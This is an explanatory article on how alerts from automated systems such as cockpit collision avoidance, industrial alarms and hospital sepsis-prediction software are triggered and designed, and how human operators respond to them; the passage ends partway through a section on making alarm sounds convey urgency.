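# Warnings from automated and AI systems: how they are designed and triggered, and how human operators respond

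## What is a warning from an automated system, and what is the operator expected to do?

A warning from an automated system is a signal that a person needs to act at once, because the system has detected a danger or reached the limit of what it can handle. It may be a sound, a light, a spoken phrase or a vibration in the controls. An alert is any signal meant to draw a person's attention to a condition, and a warning is the most severe kind. Airliners, refineries, hospital prescribing software and partly self-driving cars give alerts. So do some AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves and occasionally stop for a human decision. The operator is the person who has to respond, such as a pilot, driver, nurse or control-room worker.

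Alerts exist because automation is rarely complete. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the rest to an operator. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, the ones the designer could not think how to automate, and that designers may give little thought to supporting the operator who has to do them. The operator often learns from an alert that one of these tasks needs doing.

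### From sensor to response

An alert involves both the machine and the operator. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US aviation regulator's guidance for designers of airliner cockpits, describes a sequence that begins with a sensor and the condition that triggers the alert. The system then assigns a level of urgency and presents the alert to the crew through lights, sounds or words. It usually gives the alert when the evidence reaches a certain level, called the threshold.

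*The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes how control room operators respond to an alarm. The operator identifies the signal, diagnoses its cause and location, chooses a response and carries it out. At some point the operator also decides whether to believe the alert, and this decision can take longer than any of the other steps.

Suppose a pump is filling a storage tank at 2% of the tank's capacity per minute, and an alarm sounds when the level passes 90%. The tank will overflow five minutes later.

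| What happens | Seconds after the level passes 90% |
|---|---|
| The gauge reading crosses the threshold | 0 |
| The system, having waited to rule out a splash, sounds the alarm | 10 |
| The operator, who is on the telephone, looks at the screen | 30 |
| She has read which tank it is and what is wrong | 50 |
| She has checked a second gauge and the inflow meter, and believes the alarm | 110 |
| She sends the command to close the inlet valve | 130 |
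| The valve finishes closing | 190 |
| Without action, the tank overflows | 300 |

She has 110 seconds to spare. The equipment used 70 seconds and she used 120, half of them to check that the alarm was true. If she had been away from her desk for two more minutes, there would have been a spill even though the alarm and her response were both correct. The OPC Foundation's *Alarms*, part of a technical specification for industrial software, describes a similar timeline with several delays, and gives the purpose of the arrangement as letting the operator act before a consequence such as a spoiled product, an overflowing tank or a fire. A lower threshold would give the operator more time but would also cause more alarms during ordinary filling.

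### What an alert asks for

Some alerts only draw the operator's attention to a fact. In one of the FAA's examples, the message "DOORS" on an airliner's display can mean that more than one entry, cargo or service door is open. The crew works out what, if anything, to do.

Other alerts specify an action. A ground-proximity system calls out "pull up", and a resolution advisory, the cockpit's collision warning, tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The FAA counts resolution advisories among the most urgent warnings, even though "advisory" is the lowest category in its scale. In these cases the system has already done most of the diagnosis, and the FAA wants the spoken words to produce an immediate, instinctive correction.

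An alert can also signal that the operator should take back control from the machine. Examples are the warning that an autopilot has disconnected and the takeover request, which a driving system issues when the human needs to drive again. These alerts leave the response much more open than "Pull up", which specifies the action. A driver who takes back the wheel may have to brake, steer around something or continue in the lane, and needs to know the traffic and the road to decide which.

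The process industries, which include refineries, chemical plants and pipelines, are stricter about what deserves an operator's attention. Dunn and Sands (2020), in *How to achieve an effective and efficient alarm management program*, give the definition from the industry's main standard, ISA-18.2: an alarm is a sound or visible sign that informs the operator of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". The most important part of this definition is the required response. According to *To be an alarm or not to be*, by the industry consultancy exida, a signal should not be an alarm if all the operator can do is acknowledge it.

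The definition excludes much of what control systems display. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* lists events that the system logs for later analysis, messages for a maintenance technician or an engineer, conditions where nothing bad is imminent, notices that an automatic sequence has finished a step, and prompts for routine input such as a laboratory result. ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alert" for abnormal conditions that need assessment or action but do not qualify as alarms. The FAA uses the word in its broader and more common sense, which covers all these signals, alarms included.

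To apply the definition, engineers review a plant's alarms one at a time and record the consequence of ignoring each one, the time available and the action the operator should take. Dunn and Sands use the example of an imaginary company with about 4,500 alarms at each plant, and plan for adding or removing half of them. That figure is a planning estimate by two specialists who helped write the standards, not a measured average. They also report that one of them worked at a company that had reportable incidents after a review by a well-known contractor removed critical alarms.

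### Correct alerts, misses and false alarms

A hazard is either present or absent, and the system either gives an alert or stays silent.

| | Hazard present | Hazard absent |
|---|---|---|
| **System gives an alert** | Correct alert | False alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

When the alarm sounds, the operator does not yet know whether it is a correct alert or a false alarm. Her best guess depends on the alert's predictive value, the share of such alerts that turn out to report a real hazard. Silence is also ambiguous, because the system may have missed a hazard.

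A nuisance alert does not fit the table well, because it is correct by the system's own rule but gives the operator nothing useful to do. If foam in the tank makes the gauge read 90% when the level is really 60%, the alarm is false. But if the operators are deliberately filling the tank to 92% for a planned transfer and watching it closely, the alarm at 90% is correct but a nuisance.

The FAA defines these terms differently. Its "false alert" is one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor, while its "nuisance alert" is one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, although the system is working as designed. The two sets of definitions can classify errors by predictive software differently. If a hospital program flags a healthy patient as likely to develop sepsis, the alert is a nuisance under the FAA's definitions because the system has not failed, but a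 false alarm in the ordinary sense because the hazard is absent. The FAA's distinction is useful to engineers because it separates broken sensors, which need repair, from bad rules, which need rewriting. It matters less to the operator, because either kind of alert can lead a crew to ignore a real one later. The US regulation on cockpit alerts, as given in FAA (2022), requires designers to minimise the effects of both.

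An experiment by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, covered all four outcomes. It asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe for nine fictional patients on simulated hospital software. Each patient's list contained one medicine that would clearly do harm, among others that were safe. For some patients, the software flagged only the harmful medicine. For others, it flagged a safe medicine but not the harmful one. For the rest, it gave no alerts, and the students knew that it was not checking.

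Without alerts, students missed the harmful medicine in 49% of cases. Correct alerts reduced this to 8%, but when the software was running and failed to flag the medicine, students missed it in 78% of cases. False alarms had a similar effect. Students withheld the safe medicine in 64% of cases when the software flagged it, compared with 7% without alerts.

Researchers call this automation bias, the habit of relying on an automated cue instead of looking for information oneself. It leads people to act on wrong alerts (compliance) and to assume nothing is wrong when there is no alert (reliance). The result is striking because the researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check them against a drug reference, which was available on the same screens. But most of the students rated their own knowledge of medicines as only fair, and no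 real patient was at risk. Experienced doctors might check more, or might recognise the harmful medicine without checking.

### Controlling, supervising, or called in

Those students were doing the prescribing themselves. Many operators are less directly involved in the work, and their level of involvement matters a great deal when an alert comes.

An operator may control the process directly, like a pilot flying by hand, or supervise while a machine controls it, like a pilot using autopilot. Someone may also call in an operator from outside, such as a senior engineer whom the control room telephones or a remote worker who responds when a driverless vehicle gets stuck. Bainbridge described the supervising operator's job as monitoring the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either taking over or calling somebody more experienced. She added that the more experienced person may be no better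 prepared, because they may not have practised the skill or reviewed the relevant knowledge recently.

Research on driving describes much the same idea in terms of a control loop. In *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) noted that researchers constantly used "out of the loop" without agreeing on its meaning. They proposed definitions based on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and how closely they monitor the situation. Someone who steers and watches the road is in the loop, someone who only watches is on it, and someone who does neither is out of it. A supervising driver who starts reading a message moves out of the loop, and the car may have no way to detect the change.

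### Why supervision is hard

Bainbridge thought supervising an automated system was close to impossible for a person. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance dating back to 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system itself has stopped working. Making the operator keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

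*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a well-known experiment that supports part of her argument and complicates the rest. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. For some people, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at spotting the malfunctions it missed than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was their only task, people spotted malfunctions very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

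In that experiment, competition for attention caused the trouble, and boredom alone did little harm. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, likewise found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one. This does not quite refute Bainbridge, because the vigilance studies put the limit of sustained attention at about half an hour, and a control-room shift can last twelve hours. Divided attention also cannot explain every failure to check a machine. The students in the prescribing experiment had one task, and Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor more complicated patients made their automation bias worse.

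Even an operator who notices the alert at once knows less than she would if she had been running the process herself. Bainbridge distinguished several kinds of loss. Manual skill, especially timing, fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and set the process swinging, then be unable to tell whether the fault or her own actions caused the swings. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades. The most immediate loss is her picture of the plant's current state, which consists of the results of recent predictions and decisions and takes time to build up. If she must act quickly without it, she can act only on minimum information. The fault probably also requires unusual action, so she needs more skill than usual even though her own has faded.

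Better automation makes this worse in one respect. Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the problem the automation conundrum: as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over. A good safety record for the automation is therefore little assurance that its operator could take over when needed. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, borrowed Bainbridge's title for *Ironies of Automation* (2017) and judged that the problems she raised were still unresolved after three and a half decades of research and accident investigations.

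Automatic control can also hide a growing problem. Bainbridge warned that when a controller corrects for a developing fault, it keeps the readings normal, so the trend may not show until it is beyond control. In manually controlled plants, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. A warning can leave much less time. The woman with the filling tank had five minutes in total, and a pilot who hears "pull up" has seconds.

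## How does a system decide when to warn?

If an engineer had set the tank alarm at 80% instead of 90%, the operator would have had ten minutes instead of five, but the alarm would also have sounded during every ordinary fill that stopped at 85%. Every alerting system involves a similar tradeoff between earlier warnings and unnecessary alarms. Engineers write some alert rules by hand, and computers derive others from a model or from past cases.

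### Setting the threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, is the standard way to describe how a system decides when to warn. The system combines its sensor readings into one number that measures the strength of the evidence for a hazard, and it gives an alert when that number passes a threshold. The number is usually higher when a hazard is present, but noise makes it vary, so some harmless cases score higher than some dangerous ones. The detection rate is the share of hazards that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do.

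Suppose the evidence from each of two detectors follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When there is no hazard, the average is 0 for both. When there is a hazard, the average is 2 for the weaker detector and 4 for the better one.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate (both) | Detection rate (weaker) | Detection rate (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 98% |
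| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 84% |

With either detector, a lower threshold catches more hazards but causes more false alarms, and reducing both misses and false alarms requires better evidence. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Despite its high AUC of 0.92, the weaker detector in the table misses half of all hazards at a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

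A lower threshold also tends to give an earlier alert, because evidence builds up as a hazard approaches. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, measured this build-up at blind road junctions. Their system uses 56 microphones on a car's roof to listen for vehicles hidden behind a building, and warns the driver before they come into view. The AUC was 0.70 over the whole time that vehicles were hidden, and 0.92 in the last second before they appeared.

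Designers can set a warning threshold with the Neyman–Pearson method. They fix the highest false-alarm probability that people will tolerate, then choose the threshold that detects the most hazards within that limit. With a limit of 2%, one system that used this method detected 88% of approaching vehicles, on average 1.7 seconds before they became visible. With a limit of 5%, it detected 93%, on average 2.15 seconds before they became visible.

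A driver would have trouble judging whether a 2% limit is acceptable, so Xu and Sankar converted the limits into false alarms per hour. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour. At the 2% limit, the driver would hear one about every 34 seconds. The rate is so high partly because the system processes sound in steps of a tenth of a second and so can be wrong 36,000 times an hour, although several wrong steps in a row count as one alarm.

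Other designers could usefully copy the conversion to false alarms per hour, but these figures are very rough. Xu and Sankar had only 0.103 hours of recordings without a hazard, a little over six minutes, so their rate of 107 an hour comes from just 11 false alarms. Their 95% interval runs from 19 to 214 an hour. The recordings also came from a stationary car at five junctions, so they are weak evidence of the rate over an ordinary drive.

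### Rare hazards

An alert's predictive value depends on how common the hazard is as well as on how good the detector is. If p is the hazard's frequency, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

predictive value = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

The top of the fraction is the share of all cases that produce a correct alert, and the bottom is that share plus the share that produce a false alarm.

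If a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 cases, a million cases contain 100 hazards. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 99 of them. It also gives false alarms in 1% of the other 999,900 cases, or 9,999 times. Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 (about 1%) are real.

Catching the last hazard as well would hardly change this figure. Reducing false alarms changes it a great deal:

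| False-alarm rate | Predictive value |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91% |

For half the alerts to be real, false alarms must be as rare as correct alerts. If the hazard occurs once in 10,000 cases, the detector can therefore raise a false alarm in only about one of every 10,000 harmless cases.

The same detector would have a predictive value of 92% if one case in ten were a hazard. A developer who tests it on data with many hazards will therefore get a much higher value than an operator who uses it where hazards are rare.

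### Fixed rules: the cockpit collision system

Collisions between aircraft are very rare, so nearly all cockpit collision alerts go to crews who would not have collided. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) uses rules that engineers wrote in advance to keep the number of these alerts tolerable. The FAA made TCAS compulsory for large airliners in 1989, three years after an airliner and a light aircraft collided at Cerritos, California, killing 82 people.

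TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their transponders' replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, altitude and approximate bearing. The NTSB, the US accident board, describes this process in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its report on the 2025 Washington collision.

TCAS then estimates the time to closest approach, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at a combined 900 knots close 15 nautical miles a minute, so when they are 12 miles apart they have 48 seconds. At a closing speed of 180 knots, they would have four minutes. This is why TCAS uses time as its main trigger.

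Time alone is a poor guide to danger when one aircraft slowly overtakes another. If they are 0.3 nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots, they would meet in 36 seconds at that speed, but a small turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also uses a distance limit. When an airliner is descending below 900 feet, the system alerts the crew about 20 seconds before closest approach or at 0.3 nautical miles, whichever comes first.

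The time limits increase with altitude. Just above 1,000 feet, TCAS tells the pilot to manoeuvre about 15 seconds before closest approach, and above 20,000 feet, about 35 seconds before. Aircraft near an airport fly more slowly and much closer together, so a 35-second limit there would cause many alerts in normal traffic.

The crew usually gets two alerts. The first is a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots look for the other aircraft. A voice calls "Traffic, Traffic" and a yellow symbol appears on the display. If the threat continues, they get a resolution advisory, an instruction for avoiding the other aircraft. When both aircraft have TCAS II, the full version, the two systems coordinate their instructions to increase the separation. Resolution advisories never call for a turn, and TCAS measures bearing too imprecisely to determine which way the other aircraft is heading.

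Near the ground, TCAS suppresses its alerts in stages. Designers call a rule of this kind an inhibit.

| Height above ground (within about 100 feet) | What TCAS no longer gives |
|---|---|
| Below 1,450 feet | Instructions to descend faster |
| Below 1,100 feet | Instructions to descend |
| Below 1,000 feet | Any resolution advisory |
| Below 500 feet | Any spoken alert; the yellow word "TRAFFIC" still appears |

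The 100-foot margin depends on direction. Resolution advisories stop below 900 feet in a descent and start above 1,100 feet in a climb.

The first two inhibits exist because an aircraft at 1,000 feet has little room to descend. The inhibit on all resolution advisories dates from TCAS's development, when aircraft waiting on the ground to depart set off advisories in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, which would let TCAS ignore it, but the NTSB found that nobody had adjusted the inhibit heights.

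Fixed rules also cause nuisance alerts at higher altitudes. Suppose one airliner is flying level at 10,000 feet while another climbs towards it at 3,000 feet a minute and plans to stop at 9,000. At 8,500 feet, the climbing aircraft would reach the other's altitude in 30 seconds if it did not level off. TCAS has no information about the plan to level off, so it may give a resolution advisory although both crews are following their instructions. Engineers have changed the algorithm to reduce these alerts, but they still occur. TCAS also often gives resolution advisories when pilots have agreed to keep apart by sight, because its rules do not allow for the smaller distances normal in that case.

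### Rules from an optimisation

For ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, engineers decided how bad each outcome would be and had a computer use dynamic programming to work out when to alert.

The method starts with a description of the encounter, which covers the aircraft's relative altitude and vertical speeds, the time left before closest approach, and any advisory already in force. A probability model describes how these may change over the next second, including the chance that a pilot responds late. The designers assign a very large penalty to a near-collision, a small one to an alert, and further penalties to changes such as reversing a climb into a descent. For every possible situation one second before closest approach, a computer finds the option with the lowest expected penalty, including silence, and stores it in a table. It uses those results to do the same for two seconds before,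 then three, and so on. In flight, the system looks up its current situation in the table.

Suppose a system assigns a penalty of 10,000 points to a collision and 1 point to an alert. If the chance of collision is 1 in 1,000 without an alert and 1 in 100,000 with one, the average penalty is 10 points for staying silent and 1.1 for alerting, so the system gives the alert. If the chance without an alert is only 1 in 20,000, the average penalty for staying silent is half a point, which is less than the 1 point for the alert alone, so the system stays silent. The real calculation also accounts for the fact that a system that stays silent now can still alert a second later.

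ACAS X also uses better data. Most aircraft now broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity about once a second. ACAS X uses these broadcasts along with transponder replies, and checks the broadcasts against the replies. According to the NTSB, FAA studies found that the airliner version improved safety by 20% while giving 65% fewer alerts. These results come from simulations of recorded encounters. The airliner version was not yet in service when the NTSB published its report in January 2026, although its standards had been ready since 2018. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025, and no US rule requires airlines to switch.

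With optimisation, designers still decide how many unnecessary alerts are worth one avoided collision, and the quality of the table depends on how accurately they model the behaviour of aircraft and pilots. The airliner version also keeps fixed rules that inhibit alerts at low altitude, while draft standards for a helicopter version would allow alerts down to 100 or 200 feet.

### Alerts learned from hospital records

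Some hazards, such as sepsis, have no simple physical measure like time to closest approach. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. It can kill quickly and early treatment helps, but its first signs resemble those of many other illnesses. Developers therefore train models on the records of past patients, and the software alerts staff when a new patient's risk score is high.

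Epic, a large supplier of hospital record software, released such a model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies values for the patient's age, test results, medicines and other characteristics by weights learned from past cases, then converts the sum into a risk score. The penalty keeps the weights small so that the model does not fit chance patterns in its training data. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes.

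In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below what Epic had reported.

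More damagingly, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, 7% of all sepsis cases. Many of its correct alerts were for patients doctors were already treating. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes the same problem in an emergency department, where doctors had typically ordered antibiotics five minutes before the score reached 6. That study had only 21 patients with sepsis, so its timings are imprecise.

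Epic disputed the Michigan findings, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. Hospitals enter these codes to get paid, and they are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

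Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also learns from patient records but asks clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that it flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians assessed 89% of its alerts, an encouraging rate, and confirmed 38% of those. The 38% is not directly comparable with the Epic model's 12%, because a clinician's confirmation is not the same as a later diagnosis.

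According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and Adams and colleagues (2022) analyzed outcomes for the 6,877 who had sepsis and received an alert before antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time, a relative reduction of 18.7% according to a summary by AI CERTs, a certification company.

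The study was not randomised, and clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may have confirmed the most typical cases, or responded faster on well-staffed wards, and either could affect survival. The study is reasonable evidence that acting quickly on a correct alert helps, but weaker evidence that installing TREWS saves lives, because it does not compare hospitals with and without the system.

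Bayesian Health sells a system descended from TREWS. According to Healthcare Dive, the software reads vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other records, and puts a flag such as "sepsis risk high" in the patient's file. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared it for sale in April 2026. In a validation study of 7,732 hospital stays, reported in Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device*, the software flagged 79.4% of stays with sepsis and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. The developers had aimed for more than 80% on both measures, even at the lower end of the margin of error, so the detection rate fell short.

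AI CERTs reports a sepsis rate of about 3% for this study. At that rate, the formula gives a predictive value of 19% per stay. For individual flags, AI CERTs reports 11.7%. Most flags are therefore still false, even though this model detects far more sepsis than Epic's first model did.

Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced much better results from its own pilot of the Bayesian software, with a tenfold drop in false alerts and 46% more cases identified. The pilot included more than 3,330 patients at one hospital and compared the software with older tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cleveland Clinic to expand AI sepsis detection*. A tenfold drop from a very high starting point can still leave many false alerts. The figures also come from a press release by a hospital group that was expanding its use of the product.

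### Later evaluations and trials

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retune it using data from its own past patients. Wong also led the largest independent test of this version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version outperformed the old one at every site and every threshold, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

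The predictive value remained low. With thresholds set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. These figures overstate how often an individual alert is correct, because the model scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 288 times in a three-day stay. Only 2% to 4% of high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a similar gap. In that study, 14.5% of flagged stays were correct, but only about 4% of high scores were, which is roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

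Both ways of counting are legitimate. The figure per visit suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list, while the figure per score is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score sounded an alert. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues found that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number but did not make the remaining alerts accurate.

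The model also gives no usable score in the first hour of care if no blood count is available yet. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that gap. The study left these patients out, so the detection rates do not count them as misses.

A model with many false alarms may still help patients by prompting a useful second look, so accuracy figures alone do not show whether patients benefit. Two randomised trials in the 2026 review found faster treatment with alerts. One, with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis, combined a flag in the record with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a trial in Thailand with 574 patients, the share who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the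 median time fell by only four minutes. The effect may have been larger in the first trial partly because the message brought in a pharmacist as a second person to act on the alert.

The evidence on deaths is less certain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts, but no clear effect on admissions to intensive care. In studies that compare periods before and after an alert is introduced, other improvements in care made at the same time can be mistaken for the alert's effect. Trials that avoid this problem have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes one with lower mortality and another with no material effect on sepsis outcomes. Clearer evidence may come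 from a much larger randomised trial of a different sepsis score at the University of Maryland. Clinical Trials Finder's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* lists 150,000 planned participants and a start date of February 2026.

So far, there is fairly good evidence that sepsis alerts get antibiotics to patients sooner, and promising but inconclusive evidence that they save lives. None of these studies tested Epic's model and TREWS on the same patients, so TREWS's better record may be partly due to the hospitals, the staff or how the system prompts them to respond.

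### Calibration and drift

A learned model usually produces a score that looks like a probability. The model is calibrated if about 20% of patients with a score of 20% turn out to have sepsis, and likewise for other scores. A model can rank patients correctly without being calibrated. If it reported double every patient's true risk, the AUC would stay the same because it depends only on the patients' order, but a doctor who took the scores literally would overreact.

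Developers can often correct a system's calibration after training by comparing its past scores with what happened. When Xu and Sankar read the raw scores from their microphone system as probabilities, the scores were off by an average of 0.167. A correction learned from separate recordings reduced the average error to 0.034.

A correction that works at one hospital may not work at another. In the 2026 study, one health system needed a threshold of 14 to detect 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's second version, while another needed 37, even though each had tuned the model on its own patients. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many cases or send staff far too many alerts. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model's performance also varied by hospital, and was worse at those with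 more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

A model that worked well when a hospital installed it can also get worse over time as conditions there change, which engineers call drift. A new laboratory machine, a different mix of patients or a new habit of ordering tests earlier can all cause it. The alert can cause it too, because researchers often count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. The false alarm then enters the record as a correct alert, and the model appears more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues raised this possibility about their own results, but thought the effect was limited because sepsis rates had not changed noticeably after the new version was introduced.

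The hardest errors to catch come from inputs unlike anything in the training data, because many models become more confident on them. A simple classifier learns a boundary between dangerous and harmless cases, and its confidence increases with distance from that boundary. If such a classifier gives a 50% risk for a heart rate of 120 and 88% for 140, it will give a risk above 99.999% when a loose sensor reports 300, even though no patient in the training data had a heart rate of 300. More complex models can fail in the same way. A confidently low score is worse, because the operator gets no alert.

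Xu and Sankar tested how well their system worked at a new junction. When they kept the same sound classifier and only set the threshold on recordings from the other four junctions, the system detected 86% of vehicles at the fifth, with 97 false alarms an hour. When they also trained the classifier without recordings from the test junction, average detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour. Detection varied widely by junction, from every vehicle at two of them to one of six at another.

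Detection was even harder from a moving car, because the car's own noise masked the sounds the system needed to detect. At the 2% limit, detection fell from 88% to 29%. The original classifier's rule still detected 97% of the vehicles from a moving car, but it gave about 1,660 false alarms an hour, nearly one every two seconds.

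## What makes an urgent alert noticed and understood?

When a system issues an alert, the operator may be looking at another screen or talking on the radio. They have to notice the alert, judge how urgent it is compared with their other tasks, and work out how to respond. Designers can help with each step, though some of the standard design advice is much better supported by evidence than the rest.

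### Sound, light, voice and touch

Operators notice a light only if they are facing roughly the right way. They can hear a sound wherever they are looking, so designers usually rely on sound for urgent alerts, although conversation and other alarms can make it harder to notice. *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025) advises against using a visual signal alone for an urgent hazard, because a controller who is listening to a busy radio frequency can fail to see something unexpected in plain view. Its authors, both anaesthetists, wrote this synthesis of the research for US air traffic control, with funding from the regulator.

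The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires the more urgent alerts in airliners to get the crew's attention through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, though a vibration can replace either. Most warnings combine a general "master" light and sound with a written message that identifies the problem. For the most time-critical hazards, such as approaching the ground, the FAA wants a voice or tone used only for that hazard and a message directly in front of each pilot, so the crew does not have to look elsewhere to find out what is wrong.

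An alert can also be too loud. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend at least 10 decibels above the background noise, with a ceiling of 115 decibels for emergencies. For cockpits, the FAA accepts alerts that start 20 to 30 decibels above the background, and suggests fading the sound in over 20 to 30 milliseconds to avoid startling the crew. A former controller interviewed for *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control Phase 2* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) recalled that some alarms were so loud that controllers could not hear aircraft calling them, and that colleagues covered up some of the alarms.

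Operators also have to tell sounds apart. The FAA recommends fewer than ten different tones in a cockpit, each differing from the others in more than one respect, such as pitch and rhythm. Some air traffic control alarms would fall short of this. The radar system that US controllers use for approaches and departures has a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft are predicted to come too close. It sounds a 1,600-hertz tone in 60-millisecond pulses. The alert for an aircraft entering the airspace unannounced has the same pitch and differs only in its longer, 130-millisecond pulses. The low-altitude alert is more distinctive because it alternates between two pitches. Even so, one former controller told Ruskin and colleagues that the conflict and low-altitude alerts had sounded identical in his tower, so he had to read the screen to tell which it was, though he said the sounds might have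 changed since.

Advice on making alarms easy to locate is less settled. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin recommend pitches between 500 and 3,000 hertz as the easiest to locate, but they also cite research in which people were worst at locating sounds around 2,000 hertz and best around 250. Adding broadband noise, a hiss that covers many pitches, can help people locate an alarm, but Catchpole, McKeown and Withington (2007) found a tradeoff between how easy an alarm was to locate and how urgent it seemed.

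Touch alerts are promising for operators whose eyes and ears are busy. In simulated automated cockpits, vibrating alerts helped people detect more failures and respond faster, and looking at something else did not seem to interfere. But unexpected vibrations can startle people, and they have more trouble telling apart vibrations of different strengths than different rhythms. Nobody had used touch alerts in air traffic control when the handbook was published. Tower controllers walk around, so they would probably need a vibrating wristband.

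Speech can identify the hazard as well as attract attention. Outside aviation, Hansen and colleagues (2021) found that adding speech to emergency alarms shortened response times. But a spoken message takes time to play, and two at once can be unintelligible. The FAA also advises against a panicked voice, which crews from different cultures may interpret differently.

### Matching the sound to the danger

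In the early 1990s, the psychologists Judy Edworthy and Elizabeth Hellier and their colleagues measured what makes a sound seem urgent. They varied one acoustic property at a time and asked listeners to judge the urgency of each version. Faster, higher and less harmonious sounds seemed more urgent, as did sounds with more repetitions. The judgements roughly followed a power law:

perceived urgency = k · xⁿ

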